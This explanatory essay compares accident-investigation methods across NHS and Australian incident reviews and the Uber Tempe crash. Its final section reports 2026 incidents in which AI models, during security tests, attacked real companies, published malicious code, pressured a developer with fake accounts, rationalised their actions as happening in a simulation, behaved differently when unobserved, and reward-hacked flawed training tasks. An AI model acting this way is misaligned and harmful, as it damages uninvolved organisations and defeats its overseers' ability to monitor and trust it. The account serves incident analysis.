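Challinor and colleagues looked for the effects of the change at one large NHS mental health trust, which serves about 1.4 million people. They compared seven RCA reports from the year before the new policy with the seven systems-based reports that the trust completed in 2024. All seven of the newer reports used SEIPS.

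They also sorted the solutions using a ranking from workplace safety, which puts removing or replacing a hazard first. Design controls, such as a physical barrier, come second. Administrative measures, such as training and new procedures, come last because they work only if people change what they do.

| | RCA reports | Systems-based reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the trust completed in a year | 28 | 7 |
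| Reports studied | 7, chosen at random | All 7 |
| Incidents | 3 non-accidental deaths, 1 unexpected death, 1 decline in physical health, 1 medication error, 1 case of aggression | 5 non-accidental deaths, 2 homicides |
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Solutions | 57 | 135 |
| Administrative measures | 82% | 89% |
| Design controls | 14% | 10% |
| Hazard removed or replaced | 4% | 1% |

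The quality score comes from eight questions, each marked from 0 to 2. The published marks for the eight questions average 1.14 and 1.79, slightly above the stated totals, but the gap between them is almost the same. Three differences were statistically significant: the newer reports did more to involve the people affected, made more use of a systems approach, and focused their recommendations more on the system. They also scored higher for avoiding blame and hindsight, but those differences could be due to chance.

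The NHS designed this scoring tool to judge systems-based reports. One of its questions is whether the investigators took a systems approach, so an RCA report loses marks for using RCA. The scores are decent evidence that the trust's investigators followed the new policy, but not that the newer reports explained the deaths more accurately.

The systems-based reports had about 19 solutions each and the RCA reports about eight. Under both policies, the most common solution was to remind staff of a policy or an expected standard. One systems-based recommendation was that professionals "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". Only the RCA reports included changes to the physical environment, such as lockers to keep staff's mobile phones off the ward, or to how services were funded or commissioned, with two of each.

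The systems-based reports directed more of their solutions at the organisation, while the RCA reports more often addressed particular tasks. But Challinor and colleagues count updating a policy as an organisational measure, even though it can still depend on a nurse reading the new document. This measure appeared 25 times in the systems-based reports and three times in the RCA reports.

The new approach looks better when solutions are counted than when they are compared as percentages. The seven systems-based reports had 15 solutions in the two stronger categories, and the seven RCA reports had ten. However, the trust would have to pick out those 15 from more than 120 administrative ones. Recommendations to share a lesson were also more often tied to a further review or action in the systems-based reports (15 of 19) than in the RCA reports (two of nine).

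Seven reports of each kind is a small sample. The 192 solutions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because solutions from one report come from the same team and incident. One unusually thorough team could shift the totals. The difference between 82% and 89% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The two sets of incidents also differed. Under PSIRF the trust investigated only homicides and non-accidental deaths in this depth. Such cases often involve several services and raise more questions than a medication error, so they could produce more recommendations whatever the method. The trust also completed a quarter as many of these investigations, which may have left more time for each. But some medication errors are far easier to prevent by design than a suicide at home, which could have lowered the share of stronger measures under PSIRF. Challinor and colleagues call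 their study a like-for-like assessment, although they acknowledge the difference in incidents. Choosing only deaths from the 28 older reports, instead of sampling at random, would have made the comparison fairer.

People who work in the system are more enthusiastic. In interviews for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, every participant considered systems-based investigations more robust than RCA, and none preferred it. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, NHS staff have welcomed the change, but trusts need more oversight and support to apply it consistently. Staff and families may reasonably value a more considerate investigation even if it ends in the same reminders.

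### Three hundred Australian investigations

Bowditch and colleagues used a much larger sample of 300 investigations into the most harmful incidents of 2022 and 2023, from 56 health services in three Australian states. They sorted the contributing factors using a scheme that combined SEIPS with the levels of an AcciMap.

In nearly every report, the investigators said they had used a systems approach, but 47% of the classified factors concerned people, 19% the organisation and only 2% the external environment. In 32 investigations, all the factors concerned people, and in another 70 the investigators named no contributing factors. The category for people includes communication within a team and the patient's own illness, so the 47% does not measure how often investigators blamed somebody.

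Of the classified recommendations, 6% were strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. One investigation in five had at least one strong recommendation. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the English trust, though they look much better, because the two studies used different scales. Bowditch and colleagues, in Sydney, rated a review of an existing policy as medium, while Challinor and colleagues, in Liverpool, put it in the lowest category.

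RCA was the most common method, at 39%, and only four investigations used the AcciMap. Bowditch and colleagues suggest that the choice of methods is one reason for the narrow findings, but their study cannot show this because they did not compare the results of different methods. Paul Salmon, one of those colleagues, has also done much to develop the AcciMap. The study does show that investigators can adopt the language of systems thinking without changing where they look. The English trust may have had a milder form of this problem. Its reports mentioned the PSIRF tools, but Challinor and colleagues could not tell whether the investigators had consistently completed them.

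### Who can carry out a recommendation

An investigator may understand an incident well and still recommend a weak remedy. Suppose a nurse gives ten times the intended dose because the ward has two models of infusion pump, and one of them leaves the decimal point off its display. The ward manager can remind nurses to check the display. The hospital can buy a single model if it has the money. Only the manufacturer can change the display, and only a regulator can require the change everywhere. The investigators report to the hospital, which can approve a reminder the same week but cannot order the manufacturer to change the display.

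*The problem with root cause analysis* calls this "the problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a hazard but nobody is responsible for removing it. Hospitals usually lack the legal power, authority and money to change what their suppliers do, so an investigation tends to turn an outside problem into a task for the hospital's own staff. In STAMP's terms, the recommendation goes to a controller who has no control action that would work. A control structure would make this easier to see, but it would not give the hospital more power over the manufacturer.

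In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) spoke with 99 people involved in incident reviews in Australia and 11 international experts. In their survey, 95% agreed that reviews are valuable for improving safety, but only 58% thought that organisations consistently accept the recommendations. Participants described a "learned powerlessness" about systems-based recommendations, which led them to write weaker and cheaper ones. If this is common, training investigators in a better method will improve their analysis more than their recommendations.

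National investigators see a wider range of incidents. HSIB, the predecessor of HSSIB, made 85 safety recommendations in its first 22 national investigations and noticed similar problems in very different fields of medicine. Such a pattern is a good reason to redesign a product. PSIRF also lets a hospital review similar incidents together, as Canham and colleagues suggested, and spend the time it saves on improvements. This could matter more than the switch to SEIPS.

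The rankings of strong and weak measures also warrant caution. They reflect sensible engineering experience, but Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trials of RCA or of the solutions its teams propose. A well-rehearsed drill could protect patients better than badly designed software, even though the software would rank higher.

### Normal work or designed controls

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks investigators pay too much attention to failures. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I, in which safety means the absence of accidents and investigators look for what went wrong. In his alternative, Safety-II, researchers study how people get ordinary work done as conditions change. Rasmussen had also described how staff constantly adapt, but Hollnagel stresses that their adjustments usually turn out well, so an investigator who sees only the harmful cases will misjudge the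 adjustments. At the American hospital, someone might have learned why sponge counts went wrong by watching a few dozen ordinary operations, but not by rereading the policy.

Leveson answered in a 2020 essay, *Safety III*. She argues that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature of safety engineering, since engineers have long analysed hazards before accidents happen. She also objects to relying on people to adapt, because this can leave them to make up for poor design. In her view, designers should identify hazards and build a system that controls them, including by giving people the information and freedom they need to respond to surprises.

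*It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (Lawton, 2018) takes a position closer to the middle, arguing that poor practice in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss its original ideas. In 1991 Lawton began to study why British railway shunters, who couple and uncouple trains, broke the rules meant to protect them. About one in a thousand had been dying at work each year. Although her research concerned accidents, she had to find out how shunters worked on a normal day.

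The two approaches conflict more over what to do with evidence than over how to gather it. If staff keep departing from a procedure, a supporter of Safety-II is more likely to protect their freedom to adapt, while Leveson is more likely to redesign the task so that the dangerous departure is impossible. Which is better depends on the hazard. Challinor and colleagues point out that engineering controls suit stable hazards and standard processes, which are less common in mental health care. A ward can fit alarms to the tops of its doors to prevent hangings there, but staff still have to judge whether a patient is well enough to go home.

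## The Uber self-driving car death in Tempe: an early AI accident and a test of the methods

Researchers ran a cleaner test than the hospital studies by having the same analysts apply several methods to one accident, a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing.

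Since the Tempe crash, other AI systems under test have caused trouble outside the test, including AI models that entered real systems during security tests, but few of those cases have been officially investigated as thoroughly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists only two completed investigations of developmental self-driving systems, one into the Tempe crash and one involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. Two investigations of Waymo cars were still open.

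### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 miles an hour.

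| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
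| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but whenever the type changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a newly detected, stationary object. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. The software could have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

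With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency but did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but nothing alerted her during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

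Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the software's limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour if it had started braking at once. The more serious flaw was that the software had failed for more than four seconds to predict where she was going.

Connecticut Public (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally" and that there were no faults.

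### The driver, the company and the state

The driver had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been looking at the system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have stopped in time.

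It gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It named three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

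The driver comes first in that statement, but the board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. This was sensible, because another driver in the same job might well have stopped watching too. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times, so she was used to uneventful trips.

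Uber had reason to expect drivers to use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against doing so. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors seldom checked the videos unless somebody reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, which left the driver to both watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety management.

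The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre also found that the standard car avoided a crash dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

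If companies kept a person in the car, Arizona did not require them to apply for permission or describe their safety plans, whereas California required a permit.

### From the perception software to the governor

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, drew an AcciMap of the crash with eight levels. The levels near the top show the absence of technical standards for self-driving cars and a dispute with California, which had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state. Arrows lead from these decisions to the Arizona test programme, and from there to eight-hour shifts with one driver and the decision to switch off Volvo's braking. The bottom of the diagram shows the television programme, the software's slow classification and a brick path on the central reservation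 that looked like a place to cross.

The map links the crash to decisions by people who never met. Like Rasmussen and Svedung's map of the tanker spill, it includes some guesses. One box is about the economic growth that politicians expected from testing, but Stanton writes only that this "may have" influenced the governor.

Stanton had to work from press reports and the short preliminary report, and he warned readers that details could change. Some of his facts turned out to be wrong. He wrote that the road was unlit and recommended better lighting, but the NTSB later found that five of the six nearby street lights were working and lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. An AcciMap drawn too early can therefore lead to a recommendation based on a mistaken report. Stanton also thought that Uber had switched off Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride, but according to the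 final report, Uber did so because the two systems conflicted.

The NTSB did not use CAST either, but its findings can fill in much of a CAST analysis.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not slow down for Herzberg | She was stationary or moving along the next lane | Her earlier positions, which it had discarded |
| Safety driver | Watched her phone | Unknown; perhaps that the car could cope | A warning when the software detected an emergency |
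| Uber's managers | Removed the second person and rarely checked the videos | An attentive driver would step in | Regular information on where drivers were looking |
| Arizona's officials | Allowed tests without reviewing safety plans | Unknown | Uber's plans for managing the risk |

The handover between the first two controllers in the table stands out. The engineers relied on the driver for the hardest emergencies, and the driver seems to have relied on the car. The software held back from braking so that she could act, but it did not alert her that it was doing so. Better software, a more attentive driver or an earlier alarm to the driver could each have saved Herzberg.

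Stanton also did a short CAST analysis and concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. The final report's details about the late alarm and the unwatched videos make feedback look at least as important. But the NTSB's investigators found those details without using either method.

Uber's later changes correspond closely to the gaps in the table. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it no longer delayed braking. Uber kept Volvo's braking system on, put two people in each car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited its tests to 25 miles an hour. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

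### Eight methods and one recommendation

Stanton's AcciMap was part of a larger comparison. Britain has national bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents, but it had none for roads, where about 1,700 people were dying each year. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity running a trial of road collision investigation, asked him which method to use. He applied eight to the Tempe crash:

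- the AcciMap
- STAMP, with CAST
- the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System
- fault tree analysis, which shows the combinations of events that could produce a failure
- the bow-tie, a diagram with the causes of a hazard on one side and its consequences on the other
- STEP, the chart of what each person or machine did over time
- FRAM, Hollnagel's method for showing how ordinary variations in work combine
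- EAST, which draws networks of people, tasks and information, and which Stanton had helped to develop

The list did not include root cause analysis (RCA) by that name. The most similar methods on it were fault trees, bow-ties and STEP, and Stanton describes all three as linear methods that tend to focus on faulty components and human error.

Three experts in human factors then judged the methods against four sets of criteria.

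| Criteria | What they covered | Best rated |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the system | Six levels, from government policy to equipment | AcciMap and STAMP-CAST |
| Principles of accident causation | Several contributing factors, several actors, interactions between factors, links between levels, communication and feedback, drift towards danger, triggering events | AcciMap, with six of the seven |
| Methodological | Reliability, validity, complexity, need for experts, traceability, suitability for road accidents, a built-in classification scheme | AcciMap and fault trees |
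| Practical | Ease of use, time, training, ease of interpretation, tools needed, evidence of practical impact | AcciMap |

Stanton recommended the AcciMap with an ActorMap. The journal version of the study, *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), made the same recommendation.

The practical case is reasonable, because police forces were going to collect the data for the trial and a method that needs little training would suit them. The rest of the comparison is weaker. The second set of criteria comes from Rasmussen, and Stanton himself writes that it is perhaps no surprise that AcciMaps do well on them. (The AcciMap misses the principle of drift, because a still diagram cannot show it.) The three experts were Stanton, Guy Walker and the AcciMap developer Paul Salmon, who all co-wrote the journal version. Stanton did not recommend his own method,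 which counts in his favour.

The experts also rated the evidence of the AcciMap's reliability "medium" and gave STAMP-CAST no rating. They were judging how much evidence existed and did not test whether two people using the same method on the Tempe crash would get the same result.

### Thirty analysts, twice

Adam Hulme, Salmon and their colleagues tested this in an experiment reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They added a third method, AcciNet, which Salmon, Hulme and colleagues had introduced in *The Accident Network (AcciNet)* (2020), using the Tempe crash as the example. An AcciNet analyst starts from a network of the tasks in a system and looks at how failures combine with normal performance. In Tempe, for instance, the driver's job normally included looking down to record events on the tablet, even though this took her eyes off the road.

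Forty-three people who worked in safety or human factors attended a one-day workshop in October 2020. After withdrawals and incomplete results, the final sample was the 30 who had also repeated the whole exercise four weeks later. On each day, they learned the three methods, practised each one for half an hour on the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, and then spent an hour applying it individually to the Tempe crash.

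The researchers gave participants a description of the crash and lists of contributing factors, then tested how they arranged those factors. Participants did not have to find the causes themselves.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors supplied | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| First task | Place each factor on one of eight levels | Match each factor to a control or feedback link in a ready-made control structure | Match each factor to one of 19 tasks in a ready-made network |
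| Second task | Draw arrows between factors | Classify each factor as a type of control or feedback failure | Classify each factor with AcciNet's own scheme |

The researchers compared each participant's two sessions to see whether that person was consistent. They also compared the second session of each of ten more experienced participants with those of the other nine, to see whether different people agreed.

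### How to score agreement

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for problems such as spotting an aircraft on a radar screen. One analyst's answers count as a prediction of another's. If both put a factor on the same level, that is a hit. If they choose different levels, the first analyst's choice is a false alarm, because the second did not make it, and the second analyst's choice is a miss, because the first did not predict it. Every level that neither of them chose for that factor is a correct rejection. Three measures follow, with H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections:

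- Hit rate = H / (H + M)
- False alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)
- Matthews correlation = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The Matthews correlation uses all four counts. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete opposition. The researchers treated a hit rate above 0.80 and a false alarm rate below 0.20 as acceptable.

Suppose two analysts each sort the same 37 factors into eight levels and agree on 20 of them. Those 20 are hits, and each of the other 17 factors produces one false alarm and one miss. Each factor they agree on leaves seven levels that neither chose, and each factor they disagree on leaves six, so there are 20 × 7 + 17 × 6 = 242 correct rejections. The hit rate is 20/37, or 0.54. The false alarm rate is 17/259, or 0.07. The correlation is (20 × 242 − 17 × 17) / (37 × 259), or 0.47.

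The false alarm rate looks excellent even though the analysts disagreed about nearly half of the factors. Each factor goes in one of eight places, so two analysts who place it differently still both leave six places empty, and these count as correct rejections. If they had disagreed about all 37 factors, there would have been 37 false alarms and 222 correct rejections, a rate of 0.14, which still meets the 0.20 standard. The effect is even stronger for arrows, because each factor could connect to any of 36 others and most analysts draw only a few. The researchers acknowledge that the low false alarm rates result from the design.

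The correlation is more useful here because it accounts for chance agreement. Two people placing the 37 factors at random would agree on between four and five of them on average, but their correlation would be about zero.

### What the analysts agreed on

These are the median results for agreement between different analysts.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, first task | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
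| Hit rate, second task | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Hit rate, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| False alarm rate, both tasks | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

No method came close to the 0.80 standard for hits. STAMP-CAST did best, as STAMP had in the Sewol comparison. This result is more convincing than the earlier one because the same people used every method on the same accident. It also went against the researchers' interests, since Hulme and Salmon had helped create AcciNet and Salmon had recommended the AcciMap for road collisions.

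Most of STAMP-CAST's lead over the AcciMap comes from the second task. In the first task the two methods were 0.04 apart, which is negligible on the researchers' own scale. In the second, STAMP-CAST users chose from a list of categories, while AcciMap users had to decide which of hundreds of possible arrows to draw. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people agree more when they choose from a list. The advantage still matters to anyone choosing a method, because AcciMap analysts do have to draw arrows. The result is also consistent with the Scottish hospital exercise, in which only one causal link appeared on all three teams' maps.

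The researchers found a highly significant difference between STAMP-CAST and the other two methods, but their tests probably overstate its certainty. The 90 comparisons for each method came from only ten analysts. Each pair of analysts was counted twice, although the correlation is the same in both directions. One analyst with unusual ideas would affect 18 of the 90 comparisons.

When the researchers compared each participant's October and November analyses of the same facts, the average correlations for the three methods were almost identical, at 0.49 for the AcciMap, 0.47 for STAMP-CAST and 0.48 for AcciNet. Participants were fairly consistent in placing AcciMap factors on levels, with a hit rate of 0.76. The hit rate for arrows was only 0.36, so most of the arrows a person drew in November were not ones they had drawn in October.

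STAMP-CAST users agreed with each other about as much as with their own earlier work. This seems odd, but it is probably because the two figures come from different comparisons. The figure for agreement between users covers ten experienced participants after two rounds of training, while the figure for agreement over time covers all 30 participants and includes their first attempts.

### Agreement with experts

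Hulme, Stanton and colleagues had already compared participants' analyses with expert ones in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), using the same three methods and the same kind of scoring. All three methods achieved similar, moderate results, and the researchers judged none satisfactory.

The two studies together suggest that more agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. STAMP-CAST users agreed with each other more than AcciMap users did, but their analyses were not clearly closer to those of the experts. The scores might also have been different if other experts had written the comparison analyses.

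### What the experiment left out

The researchers gave participants the contributing factors and the CAST control structure, which are the hardest parts of an accident analysis to produce. They did this to isolate the effect of the methods, and they acknowledge that agreement would have been lower without this help. STAMP-CAST probably benefited most, because two analysts who draw different control structures have no common set of links to match their factors to.

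Other features of the experiment could have lowered agreement. The researchers call the participants expert analysts, but only eight of the 30 rated their knowledge of the AcciMap as medium or high, two did so for STAMP-CAST, and none did for AcciNet. Each analysis took one hour, whereas Canham and colleagues spent 26 hours on the insulin overdose. Experienced analysts with more time might agree more closely on a real case, or they might find more causes to disagree about. The experiment cannot show which, and it covered only one accident.

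It also did not include RCA. A hospital or company deciding whether to replace RCA therefore can't conclude that CAST would make its investigators more consistent, or that either systems method would make them less so. RCA would be easy to add to the test. Participants could sort the same 37 factors onto a fishbone diagram with eight bones, and the researchers could score the results as they scored the AcciMap levels. This would show whether the familiar categories of equipment, staff and task produce more agreement than levels of government and management.

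### Whether analysts ought to agree

Some researchers would object to testing these methods for reliability. A thermometer has to be reliable, but an AcciMap is closer to a historian's account of a war. Two good historians can emphasise different causes without either being wrong, and readers may learn more from having both accounts. On this view, the method is meant to help people think about a system, so a score that penalises every difference measures the wrong thing. Hulme and colleagues partly accept this, writing that reliability and validity fit more naturally with methods that measure something than with methods that model how the parts of a system interact. They ask readers to keep this in mind.

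They reply that a company often has one safety officer who analyses an accident alone, and managers then spend money based on the result. If another officer would have produced a different analysis, the company may miss an effective measure or adopt a harmful one. They also argue that a method has to be reliable before it can be valid, because if two analysts give incompatible answers to the same factual question, at least one must be wrong.

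The reply is strongest where an analysis leads directly to a decision. It is weaker for a workshop where people draw a map together, because arguing about it can be useful. But the comparison with historians does not explain why participants' second analyses differed so much from the ones they had made four weeks earlier. A historian who reversed most of her causal claims in a month, with no new evidence, would need to explain why. Some participants may have understood the method better the second time, but others were probably choosing arbitrarily between arrows that all seemed plausible.

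Some of the disagreement may also have been harmless. If one analyst places the removal of the second driver under company management and another places it under technical management, the scoring counts a miss and a false alarm, but both analysts could still recommend putting two people in the car. Two others might agree on the level and recommend different things. The experiment ended before anyone made a recommendation, so it did not measure agreement on recommendations, which would matter most for preventing another death.

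## AI models that entered real systems during security tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described four such incidents at length, but the account is the company's own. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, a public investigator could question the driver and examine Uber's software, videos and records.

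### Four incidents

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a common exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, a second Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident.

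An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
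| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used the result to enter a security company's systems | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Looked for targets online and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
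| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not examined this case in the same depth |

The public software library that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour, so one outside control worked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

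A separate case occurred during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as it usually did at the time, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain this case.

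### From a faulty setup to a faulty model

In July Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been misinformed about the internet and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to "recklessness", in which it pursues its task even when this could cause harm. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

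Investigations often start with the operator and work up to the organisation. Anthropic instead started with the test setup and then added the model's conduct. A company that sells a model may be more comfortable if it stops investigating once it has found a badly configured test, though Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks.

Anthropic's reports describe four kinds of cause. First, the internet connection was left open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Second, the instructions were wrong about internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. Third, oversight was limited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The fourth cause was the models' conduct.

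Anthropic has since asked outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, which would make the old statement false.

Anthropic believes that sealing the environments would have prevented the four incidents. That is probably right, but the British case shows that a model can also go too far when its testers have deliberately opened the connection. The choice of model also made a difference in a simulated version of the exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

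### CAST's questions, as an illustration

Anthropic did not use CAST in these reports. The table below lists some of the questions a CAST analyst would ask alongside the relevant parts of Anthropic's published account. It is an illustration, not a CAST analysis, which would need interviews and internal documents.

| Controller | Unsafe action | What Anthropic has explained | What remains unclear |
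|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Attacked real systems | It had false information about the internet and no limits on where to look | Whether it took the systems to be real, and why its training led to this conduct |
| Irregular and Anthropic's testing staff | Ran the exercises with an open connection | Neither knew that it was open | What each expected the other to check |
| Anthropic's monitoring staff | Did not stop runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours | They watched some high-risk tests live but mostly sampled transcripts later | Who decided that a sample was enough |
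| Anthropic's management | Let dangerous tests depend on one layer of defence | A company-wide security effort in April had overlooked tests by outside partners | Whether cost or release dates affected that choice |
| Outside evaluators | None known in these four cases | METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate them | What independent checks existed before the tests |
| Regulators | Unknown | The July report mentions no regulator | Whether any authority could have inspected the tests |

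The largest gap is the lack of detail about the "misunderstanding." If Anthropic and Irregular each thought the other was checking the connection, the remedy is to give the job to one of them. If both thought that a sealed environment needed no check, someone has to explain why they thought so. The Black Hawk shootdown involved a similar misunderstanding between controllers, but investigators could ask them what they had understood.

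The models also had little chance of finishing some exercises properly. Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets before they turned to real ones. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because models tend to look for another route when a target is offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 apparently tried to give up and could not. A CAST analyst would ask why it had no working way to stop, since a model that cannot stop is still under instructions to find the data.

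At the management level, Anthropic reports problems with how it checked training tasks. Its models learn partly by practising on tasks that reward success, and if a task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms.

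Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and behaved worse than any released Anthropic model tested in the same simulations. This shows that flawed training tasks can cause such behavior, but not that they caused it in Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had not become more common during training and that it could not find a single root cause.

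An analyst following Rasmussen would be more interested in why the company produced training tasks faster than it could check them. Competition is the likely reason, but Anthropic's account does not cover who set the pace or whether anyone objected.

Regulators might not hear of such an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death or injury, catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A break-in that exposed some data and injured nobody might not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes some violations of rights, so it could cover more of these cases, but it excludes near misses.

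### What a model believed

CAST depends on finding out what each controller believed. Investigators can question people, although their testimony is imperfect, as the F-15 wingman's changing account showed. Researchers can also question a model and read the reasoning it writes while it works. Neither source is reliable, because a model does not always write down everything that influences its actions, and its later answers may differ from its earlier reasoning.

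Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to judge the environment real. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

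This creates a problem for Leveson's precaution against hindsight, which is to look for the belief that made an action seem sensible. Anthropic's July report took much the same approach to Claude, and its analysis seems to have gone wrong as a result. The belief Mythos 5 stated may have been more a justification for its action than the reason for it. Analysts can still begin by asking what the model believed, but they have to test the answer.

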